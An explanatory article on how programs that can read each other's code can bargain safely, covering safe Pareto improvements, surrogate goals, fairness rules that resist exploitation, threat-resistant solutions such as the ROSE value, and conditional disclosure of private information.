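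The proof assumes each player is certain that programs which don't use such lists won't punish those that do, and that the other program won't respond to the additions by removing anything from its own list. It also requires that if players add outcomes at least as good for everyone as the one the selection rule would have chosen, the rule's new choice is also at least as good for everyone.

This is the same minimum as in Rabin's result about talking before play. Renegotiation reaches it even when the players are wrong about each other's programs, as long as their beliefs meet these conditions.

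### Why the guarantee can't be higher

It may seem odd to stop at (1, 1) when a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give both players 2. But adding the coin to the list can cost a player something. Suppose player 1 is sure that player 2's list contains the coin and slot 3, and thinks it contains slot 1 with probability r. If player 1 leaves the coin out, the result is slot 1 with probability r and slot 3 otherwise, for an expected payoff of

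3r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 2r.

If player 1 includes the coin, and the selection rule prefers it to slot 1, player 1 gets 2. Player 1 does better by leaving it out whenever r is above one half. If player 2 reasons the same way, neither list contains the coin, and the players end up at slot 3.

More rounds of renegotiation don't solve this. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé consider programs that renegotiate as many times as their designers like and improve both players' payoffs in every round. Each player may expect the other to concede almost everything by the last round, and so concede as little as possible in every round. If two players start at (1, 1) and each gains 0.001 per round, they have only 1.01 each after ten rounds.

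The paper proves that for any margin, however small, some beliefs that satisfy all the assumptions leave both players within that margin of the Pareto meet minimum. This holds in any game that isn't zero-sum, as long as every mixture of outcomes is possible and no outcome gives two players their best payoffs at once. A higher guarantee would need stronger assumptions about the players' beliefs.

### Does a fallback encourage tougher demands?

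The weakest assumption is that the other program won't react to the added outcomes. The argument for it is that player 2 can't benefit from reacting, because no added outcome gives player 2 more than giving in would. But reacting may not hurt player 2 either. Suppose player 2's program would have accepted slot 1 as a last resort, but removes slot 1 from its list when player 1's list includes slot 3. Player 2 gets 1 whether or not its program does this, but the removal reduces player 1's payoff from 3 to 1.

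DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) accepts a version of this objection. The 2025 algorithm offers its fallback to any program of the right type, however hard that program bargains, which invites exploitation. DiGiovanni proposes making the offer conditional, so that player 1's program would add slot 3 only if player 2's program didn't respond by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni expects this to be straightforward but says it still needs a formal check.

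Expecting a fallback can also make a player more demanding before any program has read another. Suppose player 2 thinks player 1 will insist on slot 1 with 80% probability and give in to "always slot 2" with 20% probability. Without renegotiation, insisting on slot 2 has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so player 2 does better to accept slot 1 and get 1. If player 2 expects a clash to end at slot 3, insisting has an expected payoff of 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Player 2 now insists, and if player 1 also insists, player 1 gets 1 instead of 3.

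Once player 2 has decided to insist, player 1 still does better with the fallback than without it. The improvement is safe relative to the programs the players wrote, but expecting it can lead them to write different programs. Insurers have the same problem when cover makes their customers careless.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions that players might impose on each other to prevent this. Under *participation independence*, a player makes the same demands as if the other player had not taken part in the improvement. The simple renegotiation program meets this condition because players submit simultaneously, so nobody can adjust their default to the other's choice. Under *foreknowledge independence*, a player makes the same demands as if they had known in advance that the other wouldn't take part. Player 2 violates this condition in the example, because they would have accepted slot 1 without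 the prospect of a fallback. Whether players need foreknowledge independence is an open question.

The results also assume that neither player can influence the other's choice by committing first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption, but the incentives in a race to commit are different and need separate study.

### How much must the programs be able to read?

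Line 1 of the renegotiation program has to recognise another program of the same type. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), interviewer Daniel Filan recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which many programs looked for a string of characters that meant "I will cooperate with you". He says that this doesn't quite make sense if you think it through, but that such shortcuts can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation.

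Such a label would be risky in renegotiation. Suppose two programs in Chicken agree to replace a crash with both drivers swerving. A program that carried the label but went straight anyway would get 5 instead of 3. To be safe, a program has to check that the other will carry out the replacement. It can compare all of the other program's text except the default and the list, but this is as brittle as any other exact comparison.

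Line 2 requires even more, because it depends on what the other player's default would have done. The conditional lists also require each program to verify how the other would have responded to a different list. An opponent that can't check such details may check something cruder, such as whether a program renegotiates at all. DiGiovanni notes that the opponent might then bargain harder against every program that does, which would violate the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation.

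A *surrogate goal* might need less inspection. A player gives their agent an extra goal, such as preventing other people from burning their own money, which the agent cares about as much as protecting the player. Someone who wants to extract a concession can then threaten to burn money instead of hurting the player. If the agent refuses and they carry out the threat, the player is unharmed. DiGiovanni suggests that the other side might need to verify only that the agent has the new goal, but leaves open whether this would be enough.

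Researchers can also build agents that behave roughly this way. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests four methods for making language-model agents react to threats of burning money as they react to ordinary threats. Scaffolding methods, which add code to structure the model's work, did best, followed by fine-tuning (additional training) and then simple prompting.

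### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Some safe Pareto improvements don't need readable code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that an observer can check from the players' actions, so that a court or the players' reputations can enforce them. In their main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can assert its claim by announcement or by sending its navy.

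| | Country 2 announces | Country 2 sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 announces | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Country 1 sends navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters. Neither would do so by default, because claiming only the disputed part gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does. But if both claimed the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1, a higher total than any outcome in the table.

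The countries can use this larger total by playing a *token game*. Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each combination. If country 1 writes "navy" and country 2 writes "announce", for example, both claim the whole seaway. Country 1 is the one to send its navy with probability 2/3, and country 2 with probability 1/3. Their expected payoffs are

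country 1: ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × (−1) = 5
country 2: ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 8 = 2.

The lotteries turn each original payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and 5 stays at 5. The paper's table gives −5.5 for two navies, but the formula gives −4. The countries can achieve −4 with a 50–50 lottery between both announcing and both sending navies to the disputed part.

Because every payoff changes by the same formula, sending the navy is better in both games only if the other country announces with a probability above 10/13. If the countries therefore choose as they would have in the original game, neither ends up worse off, whatever they choose. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows how to derive such comparisons from the assumptions that players ignore actions that are always worse than some other action, and that they play games with the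 same structure in the same way. Neither assumption specifies which equilibrium the players will choose.

However, token games can't replace renegotiation in the Scheduling Game. Slots 1 and 2 are already efficient, so a safe improvement has to leave their payoffs unchanged. For player 1, those payoffs are 3 and 1. The only formula mv + b that preserves both has m = 1 and b = 0, so a mismatch still gives player 1 a payoff of 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the same obstacle arises in any two-player game where the possible default outcomes include at least two different efficient payoff pairs.

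Their 2026 paper adds payments between the players, which make token games useful in many more cases. In a version of Chicken where player 2 can also concede outright, conceding pays 8 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. Player 2 would never concede by default, but player 1 can promise to hand over 3 if player 2 does. The players then get 5 and 3, instead of the 5 and 1 they get when only player 2 swerves. In randomly generated games, payments substantially increased the number and size of safe improvements. They don't help in the Scheduling Game, because slots 1 and 2 already give the highest possible total of 4. Players could still find an improvement there by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token game's result. This method works in almost any game where the total payoff isn't fixed.

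The 2025 paper also considers players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They can promise to replace any inefficient result with a better one, such as slot 3 instead of a mismatch, and this works whenever the default might be inefficient. A government might be able to credibly reveal its default if everyone already knew that it would follow the recommendation of a forthcoming report. Most players would find this harder, and one who expected a generous replacement could exaggerate how aggressive their default was.

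## How can a program refuse unfair terms without losing every deal?

The renegotiation guarantee adds nothing in the ordinary ten-coin game, so the players need another way to handle incompatible demands. A player's *fair point* is the division that their program treats as fair. For example, player 1's fair point might be 6–4 and player 2's might be 5–5.

If player 2's program accepts any offer, player 1 can read the program and offer one coin. If the program refuses anything below five coins and player 1 offers four, both players get nothing, even though they disagree by only one coin and may both be sincere about what is fair.

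### Accepting less, but only at a price

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a rule between these two. A player may accept less than their fair share, but only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal that player considers fair.

The example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code and can therefore make binding agreements. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

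| Agreement for the four rounds | Player 1's total | Player 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 8 | 8 |
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| Player 2 defects once, otherwise both cooperate | 9 | 14 |

Player 1 considers a total of 12 for each player fair. Player 2's program will agree only to 9 for player 1 and 14 for player 2, and will otherwise always defect. Accepting would raise player 1's total from 8 to 9, but player 1 should refuse, because any opponent who could read in its program that it accepts such terms would never offer better ones.

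Now suppose player 2 sincerely believes that 11, 13 is fair. If player 1 accepted that, other players would have a reason to adopt similar beliefs. But player 1 can safely accept 10, 11. Player 2 then gets 11, which is less than the 12 available at player 1's fair point, so holding out for more hasn't paid. Player 2 can accept for the same reason, because player 1 gets 10 instead of 11. Both also do better than 8. (The figures are only illustrative. If player 1 gets 11, player 2 can get at most 12⅔.)

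Each program can carry a list of such compromises. The list starts at the program's fair point, and each later entry is worse for both players, as in (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The programs look for a point that is on both lists, and play the Nash equilibrium if there is none.

The other side must still lose something after using its outside options. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller offers a buyer only half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price. If the buyer can get the same offer from another seller, it ends up with all the paperclips at that price and loses nothing.

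### The accept-with-probability rule

A player can also create compromises by randomising. *Ultimatum game* describes Yudkowsky's later suggestion for a game in which a proposer offers a division of ten dollars and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the responder thinks 5 coins is fair, but the proposer keeps 6 and offers 4. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects 6p coins, which is less than 5 when p is below 5/6. At 83%, the proposer expects 4.98 coins and the responder expects 3.32. The proposer would have done slightly better by offering 5, and the responder still makes a deal most of the time.

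The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let F be what the other side would get at your fair point, k what it would get if you accepted its terms, and d what it would get if you refused. Its terms don't pay if

pk + (1 − p)d < F, which means p < (F − d)/(k − d).

In the ultimatum game d is zero, so the limit is F/k. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the same limit for players who regard half as fair. It also points out that a sensible responder accepts a larger offer at least as often as a smaller one, so the rule amounts to drawing a minimum acceptable offer at random.

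| Proposer keeps | Offer | Limit on acceptance | Responder expects at the limit | How often people accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 96% |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 3.33 | 79% |
| 7 | 3 | 71% | 2.14 | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 63% | 1.25 | 27% |
| 9 | 1 | 56% | 0.56 | 20% |

The last column comes from an experiment cited in *Ultimatum game*. People refuse low offers far more often than the rule requires, so a proposer who keeps 7 expects only 3.15 against them, compared with nearly 5 against the rule.

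The rule also applies to threats. In Chicken, a driver who always goes straight gets 5 if you swerve and 0 if you crash, compared with 3 if both swerve. If you swerve with a probability just under 3/5, that driver averages slightly less than 3, so the threat gains them nothing. Your expected payoff is about 0.6, compared with 0 for DUPOC.

Resisting a threat that has already been made can be expensive. In the earlier savings example, player 1 demands 7 coins and will otherwise spend one coin to destroy five of player 2's. The limit on player 2's probability of giving in is (5 + 1)/(7 + 1) = 3/4. Just below that limit, player 1 expects just under 5 coins, so the threat isn't worth making. But if player 1 makes it anyway, player 2 expects only about ¾ × 3 − ¼ × 5 = 1, compared with 3 from always giving in.

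### What if each side thinks it deserves six?

Suppose player 1's fair point is 6–4 and player 2's is 4–6. If player 1 proposes to keep 6, player 2 accepts with probability just under 4/6. Player 1 expects almost 4 coins and player 2 expects almost 2.67. If player 1 proposes 5–5, player 2 accepts with probability just under 4/5, and both expect almost 4.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule, under which each player gets what the *other* player thinks is fair for them. Here each player gets four coins, and the other two go to neither. In general, if the players claim c₁ and c₂ coins and the claims total more than ten, player 1 gets 10 − c₂ and player 2 gets 10 − c₁. They lose c₁ + c₂ − 10 coins, the amount by which their claims exceed ten.

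Yudkowsky's proposal adds a penalty. For every coin by which a player falls short of their own claim, the other player must lose some further amount, s, below what that claim would have left them. When both players claim 6, each gets x coins, where

x = 4 − s(6 − x), so x = (4 − 6s)/(1 − s).

Each player gets Armstrong's 4 coins when s = 0, 3.78 when s = 0.1 and 2 when s = 0.5, so both do better without the penalty.

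Without a penalty, a player's claim has no effect on that player's own payoff. Player 1 could raise their claim from 6 to 9 and still get 4, while player 2's share fell from 4 to 1. Commenters pointed out that a slightly spiteful player would do this, and that others could demand something in return for not doing it. With s = 0.1, the higher claim reduces player 1's payoff from 3.78 to 3.44, so even a small penalty deters someone who has nothing else to gain. One commenter expected that programs able to read each other perfectly could bring the penalty close to zero, while those less sure of each other would need a larger one.

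### Nonexploited bargaining

Garrabrant's series of posts *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) extended Yudkowsky's idea to any game with finitely many players and actions. In the post on nonexploited bargaining, an outcome specifies how likely each player is to take each action. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains every outcome that the player counts as not exploiting it. The procedure picks an outcome that is efficient among those in every player's fair set.

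The theorem states that such an outcome always exists, provided that each fair set comes from a rule that assigns acceptable responses to the players' choices. The rule must meet three conditions:

- It always allows the player at least one acceptable response.
- Any random mixture of acceptable responses is also acceptable.
- Acceptable responses don't disappear abruptly. If a series of choices approaches a limit, and acceptable responses to them approach a limit too, the second limit is an acceptable response to the first.

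These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees an outcome in which each player's behaviour is an acceptable response to the others'. We can find an efficient outcome by taking the common outcomes that are best for player 1, then the best of those for player 2, and so on.

The post illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2 points. If players 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p and q, their payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q. Suppose each player feels exploited if the other gets more. Player 1's fair set is then every outcome with p ≤ q, and player 2's is every outcome with q ≤ p. The sets overlap where p = q, and the best of those outcomes is for both players to cooperate every time.

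In a second example, each player thinks they should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore claims a payoff of 1.1 and would leave the other 0.8. Each applies a penalty of 0.1, as in the coin example. The best outcome that both accept gives each player about 0.77, compared with 1 if both always cooperated.

The theorem guarantees that some outcome is acceptable to both players, but not that it is a good one. If each player accepts only their best replies, the fair sets meet the conditions, but in the prisoner's dilemma they overlap only at mutual defection. The theorem also doesn't protect a player who is willing to cooperate whatever the other player does. Every remaining outcome is then efficient, but the procedure may choose one in which the other player always defects.

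With more than two players, bystanders cause a further problem. Suppose a third person takes no action but wants the other two to do badly, so the three payoffs always add up to zero. Then no change can help one player without hurting another, so every outcome counts as efficient, including mutual defection. A follow-up post, *Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, solves this by recording whose actions each player depends on. The first two players don't depend on the bystander, so the procedure ignores the bystander when looking for improvements for them.

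A commenter showed that a tiny change to the payoffs brings the problem back. If the bystander must give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ of payoff to one of the two players, and can choose which, both players depend on the bystander. Garrabrant agreed that the series had no satisfactory account of dependence, and has since stopped working on it.

### Removing the gain from threats

Nash's threat model and the related solution of Kalai and Kalai reward a player for being able to do more damage. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* traces this to the contest that sets the players' shares, in which each side maximises its own payoff minus the other's. The next post in the sequence (2022) introduced the *ROSE value* ("random-order surplus extraction"). Under it, each player maximises only their own payoff.

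It applies most simply to two players who can pay each other. Suppose player 1 commits to an action first. Player 2 would then do whatever is best for player 2, so if player 1 wants something else, player 1 has to pay player 2 enough to make up the difference. The most that player 1 can get in this way is

e₁ = max over a₁ of [max over a₂ of (u₁ + u₂) − max over a₂ of u₂],

where a₁ and a₂ are the players' actions and u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs. Player 2 gets the rest of M, the largest total the players can reach together. If player 2 goes first, player 2 gets e₂ and player 1 gets the rest. The ROSE value is the average of the two orders:

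player 1: ½M + ½(e₁ − e₂)
player 2: ½M + ½(e₂ − e₁).

For example, suppose player 2 chooses between option A, which gives player 1 nothing and player 2 six coins, and option B, which gives each of them four. Then M is 8, e₁ is 8 − 6 = 2, and e₂ is 6. The ROSE value is 2 for player 1 and 6 for player 2, so player 2 chooses B and player 1 gives player 2 two coins.

Now give player 1 a weapon that can destroy some of player 2's coins at no cost.

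| Player 1's weapon | Kalai and Kalai's solution | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 7 | 2, 6 |
| Can destroy 5 coins under either option | 3.5, 4.5 | 2, 6 |
| Can destroy 20 coins under either option | 11, −3 | 2, 6 |
| Can destroy 20 coins, but only if player 2 chooses A | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |

In the second and third rows, using the weapon would reduce the total and player 2's best alternative by the same amount, so their difference, e₁, doesn't change and the weapon is worthless in bargaining. In the earlier example with the savings, the ROSE value gives each player 5, whereas Nash's model gives 7 and 3.

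The last row shows that a threat can still help player 1 under the ROSE value. If player 1 has a weapon that punishes only option A, player 2's best choice becomes B, which raises e₁ from 2 to 4. But a more powerful weapon of the same kind would gain player 1 nothing more.

The ROSE value is also related to Armstrong's rule. In the last row, player 1 would leave player 2 with 4 coins by going first, and player 2 would leave player 1 with 2. If each regards the result of their own first move as fair, Armstrong's rule gives them 2 and 4 coins, respectively. Splitting the remaining 2 coins evenly gives the ROSE value of 3 and 5.

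With more players, the value is an average over every order in which they could move. The players always share the largest possible total, and each gets at least what they could guarantee for themselves. But if the players can't pay each other, a game can have several ROSE solutions, so they have to bargain over which one to use.

### Where do fair points come from?

Yudkowsky assumes that each player already has a fair point and doesn't explain how to find one. Splitting payoffs equally doesn't solve this, because payoffs have no natural common scale. Doubling all of player 2's payoffs would leave player 2's preferences unchanged but turn an equal split of 12, 12 into 12, 24.

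Reasonable principles can also conflict. In the earlier example with the five-coin purse, the Nash solution gives each player 5 coins, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 6⅔ to player 1 and 3⅓ to player 2. If each player adopts the principle that favours them, Armstrong's rule gives 5 coins to player 1 and 3⅓ to player 2, and 1⅔ coins go to waste. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that safe Pareto improvements have the advantage of not requiring players to agree on what is fair.

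*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this conflict in agents that learn by trial and error. It uses the term *normative disagreement* for when designers train agents separately to follow incompatible principles. Its simplest example is a version of the battle of the sexes. Meeting at one concert gives the players 4 and 1, meeting at the other gives them 2 each, and failing to meet gives them nothing. The first concert has the highest total payoff, the second is best for the worse-off player, and a fair coin toss between them has the highest product of expected payoffs.

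The researchers trained agents with two methods that usually lead to cooperation, then paired agents that had trained separately. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the pairs typically cooperated. In two bargaining games, pairs that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different principles did much worse. In one game, some agents also mistook a partner's different principle for defection and punished the partner.

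Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles. If its partner seemed to be following a different principle, the agent drew another from its own set, and it punished only real defection. In the repeated concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no principle in common. But an agent that accepted two principles followed whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on. Yudkowsky's penalty addresses this weakness by leaving a stubborn partner worse off. These agents didn't read each other's code, but they knew each other's payoffs.

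Designers of language models often don't choose a fair point explicitly. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites research by Bhattacharya and colleagues, which found that fairness in these models' bargaining comes from their initial training and isn't explicitly guaranteed. It also cites evidence from Lewis and colleagues that further training to maximise reward can make a negotiator's deals lopsided.

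A shared habit of equal splits would prevent some clashes but can be wasteful. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models divided resources between projects with different needs. They asked for equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and in about half of those rounds an unequal split would have been better for the pair.

### Does a self-serving fair point pay?

A designer might program in a fair point that they don't believe is fair. Whether this earns more depends on how many opponents will accept it. Suppose a designer chooses between claiming 5 coins and claiming 6. Some opponents are pushovers who accept either claim, and the rest claim 5 and apply the penalty s. Claiming 6 gains one coin against a pushover and loses s/(1 − s) coins against anyone else. Claiming 6 therefore earns more on average exactly when pushovers make up more than a fraction s of the opponents.

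With a penalty of 0.1, exaggerating is worthwhile only if more than one opponent in ten is a pushover, but with no penalty, a single pushover is enough. Yudkowsky makes the same point without a formula, and adds that if every designer exaggerates, they destroy a lot of value when their programs meet. *Ultimatum game* suggests that people may refuse low offers so often because a harsh response makes it less tempting to look for pushovers.

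Players also have an incentive to concede. Against an opponent known to claim 6 and apply a penalty of 0.1, a player who also claims 6 gets 3.78, while one who claims 4 gets 4. But a program that always concedes in this way gives others a reason to claim 6.

The discussion in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) raises a deeper objection. The target of a threat wants a fixed policy of resisting, so that others will give up making threats. The threatener likewise wants a fixed policy of threatening, so that targets will give in. If both adopt their policies, the threatener carries out the threat. Some factor, such as cooperation between targets, may favour one side, but the probability rule alone doesn't determine who adapts to whom. *Ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a general theory of rational choice.

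### How can a program tell a threat from an offer?

Before applying the rule, a program has to decide whether it is facing a threat. If a bank warns that it will repossess a house unless the borrower pays the mortgage, the borrower should usually pay. One commenter on the 2024 post suggests that a warning is only a promise to act in one's own interest if carrying it out leaves the side that made it no worse off than if it had never given the warning. The bank passes this test, but player 1 in the savings example doesn't, because destroying player 2's savings costs player 1 a coin.

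The test is harder to apply when the other side hides its motives. A driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, because refusing to swerve won't make boulders fall less often. But if drivers always swerve for boulders, someone who wants the road to themselves has a reason to act like a boulder. Businesses do something similar when they give customer service staff no authority to negotiate.

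The post suggests looking at who benefits, and treating the boulder as a threat if someone made it to influence drivers. Readable code helps only partly, because it may show that a program will never back down but not why its designer wrote it that way. The rule also requires information about the other side's payoffs. For a program without that information, the post recommends never giving in to threats, which brings back the losses the rule was meant to avoid.

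### Repeated offers and many players

The probability rule works for a single, final offer. Suppose a proposer can try again after a refusal. The proposer first offers 1 coin, which the responder accepts with probability 5/9, and after a refusal offers 5. The proposer's expected payoff is then

5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 5 = 7.2,

which leaves the responder 2.8. The responder could refuse to consider any second offer, but would then miss deals when the proposer has a good reason to improve the terms, such as new information about what the coins are worth. The post's author suggests refusing every unfair offer until the other side makes its last one, and randomising only then. But the responder may not be able to tell which offer is the last, or whether an improvement reflects new information or is just a tactic.

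Losses also grow with the number of players. If a deal needs the consent of ten programs, and each accepts independently with probability 5/6, it goes through only about 16% of the time. With shared randomness, the programs could all accept or refuse together, and the deal would go through 5/6 of the time. If their fair points differed, the most demanding program would determine the probability of a deal.

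Real negotiations also involve many issues at once, so players' fair points can differ in more ways than in a deal over ten coins. One commenter argues that the rule could then be almost as wasteful as never giving in, unless players adjust their fair points after failed deals. But if others know that a player will adjust, they have a reason to start with a larger claim.

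## Can programs with private information reach efficient deals?

To follow the rules in the previous section, a program needs information about how much the other player values each outcome, and the other program's code may not contain it. For example, a seller's program might read the seller's cost from a private file. A buyer who reads all of the program's code can then see how it uses the cost but not what the cost is. Private information like this can block deals that both players want.

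### How hidden values block a sale

Suppose a seller has an object that costs them c to give up and is worth v to a buyer. Each number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each player knows only their own. If both players knew both numbers, they could trade whenever v is greater than c, at a price halfway between. Counting cases without a trade as zero, the gain from trade would average

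∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (v − c) dc dv = 1/6.

When the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are private, each player has a reason to misstate their own number. Suppose both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. The players then trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.2.

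In this equilibrium the players trade with probability 9/32 and gain 1/2 on average when they do. The expected gain is therefore 9/64, about 84% of what full information would allow. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other way of bargaining does better, under three conditions:

- Each player does best by reporting their number honestly if the other does. Economists call such a scheme *incentive compatible*.
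- Neither player expects to lose by taking part, whatever their own number is.
- Nobody else puts in money.

The first condition doesn't exclude any equilibrium. Suppose the players in a bargaining game instead report their numbers to a machine that bargains for them exactly as they would have in equilibrium. A player who lied would make the machine bargain as if they had a different number. They could have bargained that way in the original game and would not have gained from it, so reporting honestly is best.

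The textbook page *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why full efficiency is impossible. To make the buyer and seller report honestly, an efficient scheme has to give each of them the entire gain from trade, which averages 1/6. That requires 1/3 in total, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the rest. The problem arises whenever the ranges of possible costs and values overlap and every number in them is possible. A fixed price of 2 would be efficient if the cost could only be 1 or 4 and the value only 0 or 3.

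Readable commitments don't remove this limit. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) studied players who learn their private information and then make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. Their equilibrium payoffs still have to be incentive compatible. In the sale, where either player can refuse to trade, such players can't get more than 9/64 between them.

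### Why players might disclose everything

The limit assumes that players can only report their private facts, not prove them. If they can prove them, a classical 1981 argument by Milgrom and by Grossman suggests that all players will disclose their facts.

Suppose an army's strength is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and its country wants to appear strong. If nobody discloses, a rival assumes the average, 5.5, so countries with a strength of 6 or more do better by proving their strength. The rival then infers that a silent country has a strength between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so countries with strengths of 4 and 5 disclose too. This continues until every country with a strength above 1 discloses, and the rival can infer that a silent country has a strength of 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

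Unravelling can fail if disclosure is costly, or if the rival isn't sure that the country has any proof to show. It can also fail because the rival would use the information against the country that disclosed it. Suppose everyone knows that a buyer values an object at 1, and the buyer makes a single final offer. If the seller proves that their cost is 0.2, the buyer offers 0.2 and the seller gains nothing. If the seller stays silent, the buyer offers 0.5, the price p that maximises p(1 − p), and the seller gains 0.3.

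*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games like this one, in which the informed player doesn't favour full disclosure. Their equilibrium payoffs are almost exactly those the informed player could reach by committing in advance to a rule for what the other player learns. But in some of these equilibria, the informed player is worse off than if disclosure were impossible.

### A country with a weak point

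*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the danger of disclosure with two countries that dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share. If country 2 refuses, they go to war and the winner takes the territory. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Suppose war lowers each country's payoff by 0.1, and a weak army wins 30% of the time and a strong one 70%.

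| | Country 2 is weak | Country 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1's expected payoff from war | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Country 2's expected payoff from war | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong, it can offer 0.6, which either type would accept, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.2, which only a weak country would accept. The low offer has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, which is more than 0.4, so country 1 makes it. If country 2 is strong, it refuses, and the resulting war wastes 0.2.

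A strong country 2 could let inspectors see its army, and country 1 would then offer 0.6. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is country 2's weak point. Suppose a surprise attack on the weak point raises country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers country 2's by 0.2, while an attack on the wrong place lowers country 1's payoff by 0.15. Country 1 won't attack if it has to guess, but it will after an inspection. Country 2 would then end up with 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so it prefers war to disclosure.

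### Disclosing only to a committed counterpart

The solution is a program that discloses a fact only if the other player's program is committed to using it as agreed. Country 2 would admit inspectors only if country 1's program would then offer an agreed share and not attack the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton model this as a *Bayesian game*, in which each player i has a *type*, tᵢ, containing all their private information. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. After learning their type, each player submits a program with two functions. The disclosure function discloses either the full type or nothing to each other player, and it cannot disclose a false type. The response function chooses an action in the base game. Both functions can depend on the other programs, and the response can also depend on shared randomness and on the types other players disclose.

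The equilibrium program works like this:

```
for each other player j:
    if j's program is the agreed one: disclose my type to j
    otherwise: disclose nothing to j
if every other program is the agreed one:
    play my part in the target outcome for our types
otherwise: play my part in punishing the deviator
```

Disclosure depends on the other program's identity and not on whether it discloses first, so the programs don't wait for each other.

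The folk theorem for these games has two conditions. The target payoffs must be *feasible*, meaning that the players could produce them with shared randomness if they knew everyone's type. They must also be *interim individually rational*. This means that for each player j the others have a punishment, τ₋ⱼ, which may depend on their own types t₋ⱼ, such that every type of player j gets at least as much from the target as from the best reply to the punishment:

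xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max over aⱼ of E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ₋ⱼ(t₋ⱼ)) | tⱼ].

Here xⱼ(tⱼ) is player j's expected target payoff, t lists all the players' types, aⱼ is an action of player j, and E[… | tⱼ] averages over the other players' possible types. The same punishment has to work against every type of deviator, because a deviator may not have disclosed their type.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet both conditions. If player j alone submits a different program, the others still disclose their types to one another, so they can coordinate the punishment. They disclose nothing to player j, who must reply without knowing their types. The second condition ensures that player j can't gain. Conversely, if a program profile gave some type less than it could get against every punishment, a player of that type would do better by submitting a different program.

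The payoffs don't have to be incentive compatible, because nobody can claim a false type. In the sale, the players can aim to trade at the midpoint whenever v is greater than c. Each gets half the gain and a deviator gets no trade, so the programs reach the full 1/6. In the dispute, the countries can avoid war whatever country 2's type. An efficient outcome must also meet the second condition, although the paper describes the theorem as covering every efficient outcome. For example, giving country 1 the whole territory is efficient, but country 2 would rather fight.

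The theorem leaves open how the countries divide what they save by avoiding war.

| | Country 1 expects | Weak country 2 gets | Strong country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shares equal to the chances of winning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Country 2 gets its payoff from war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

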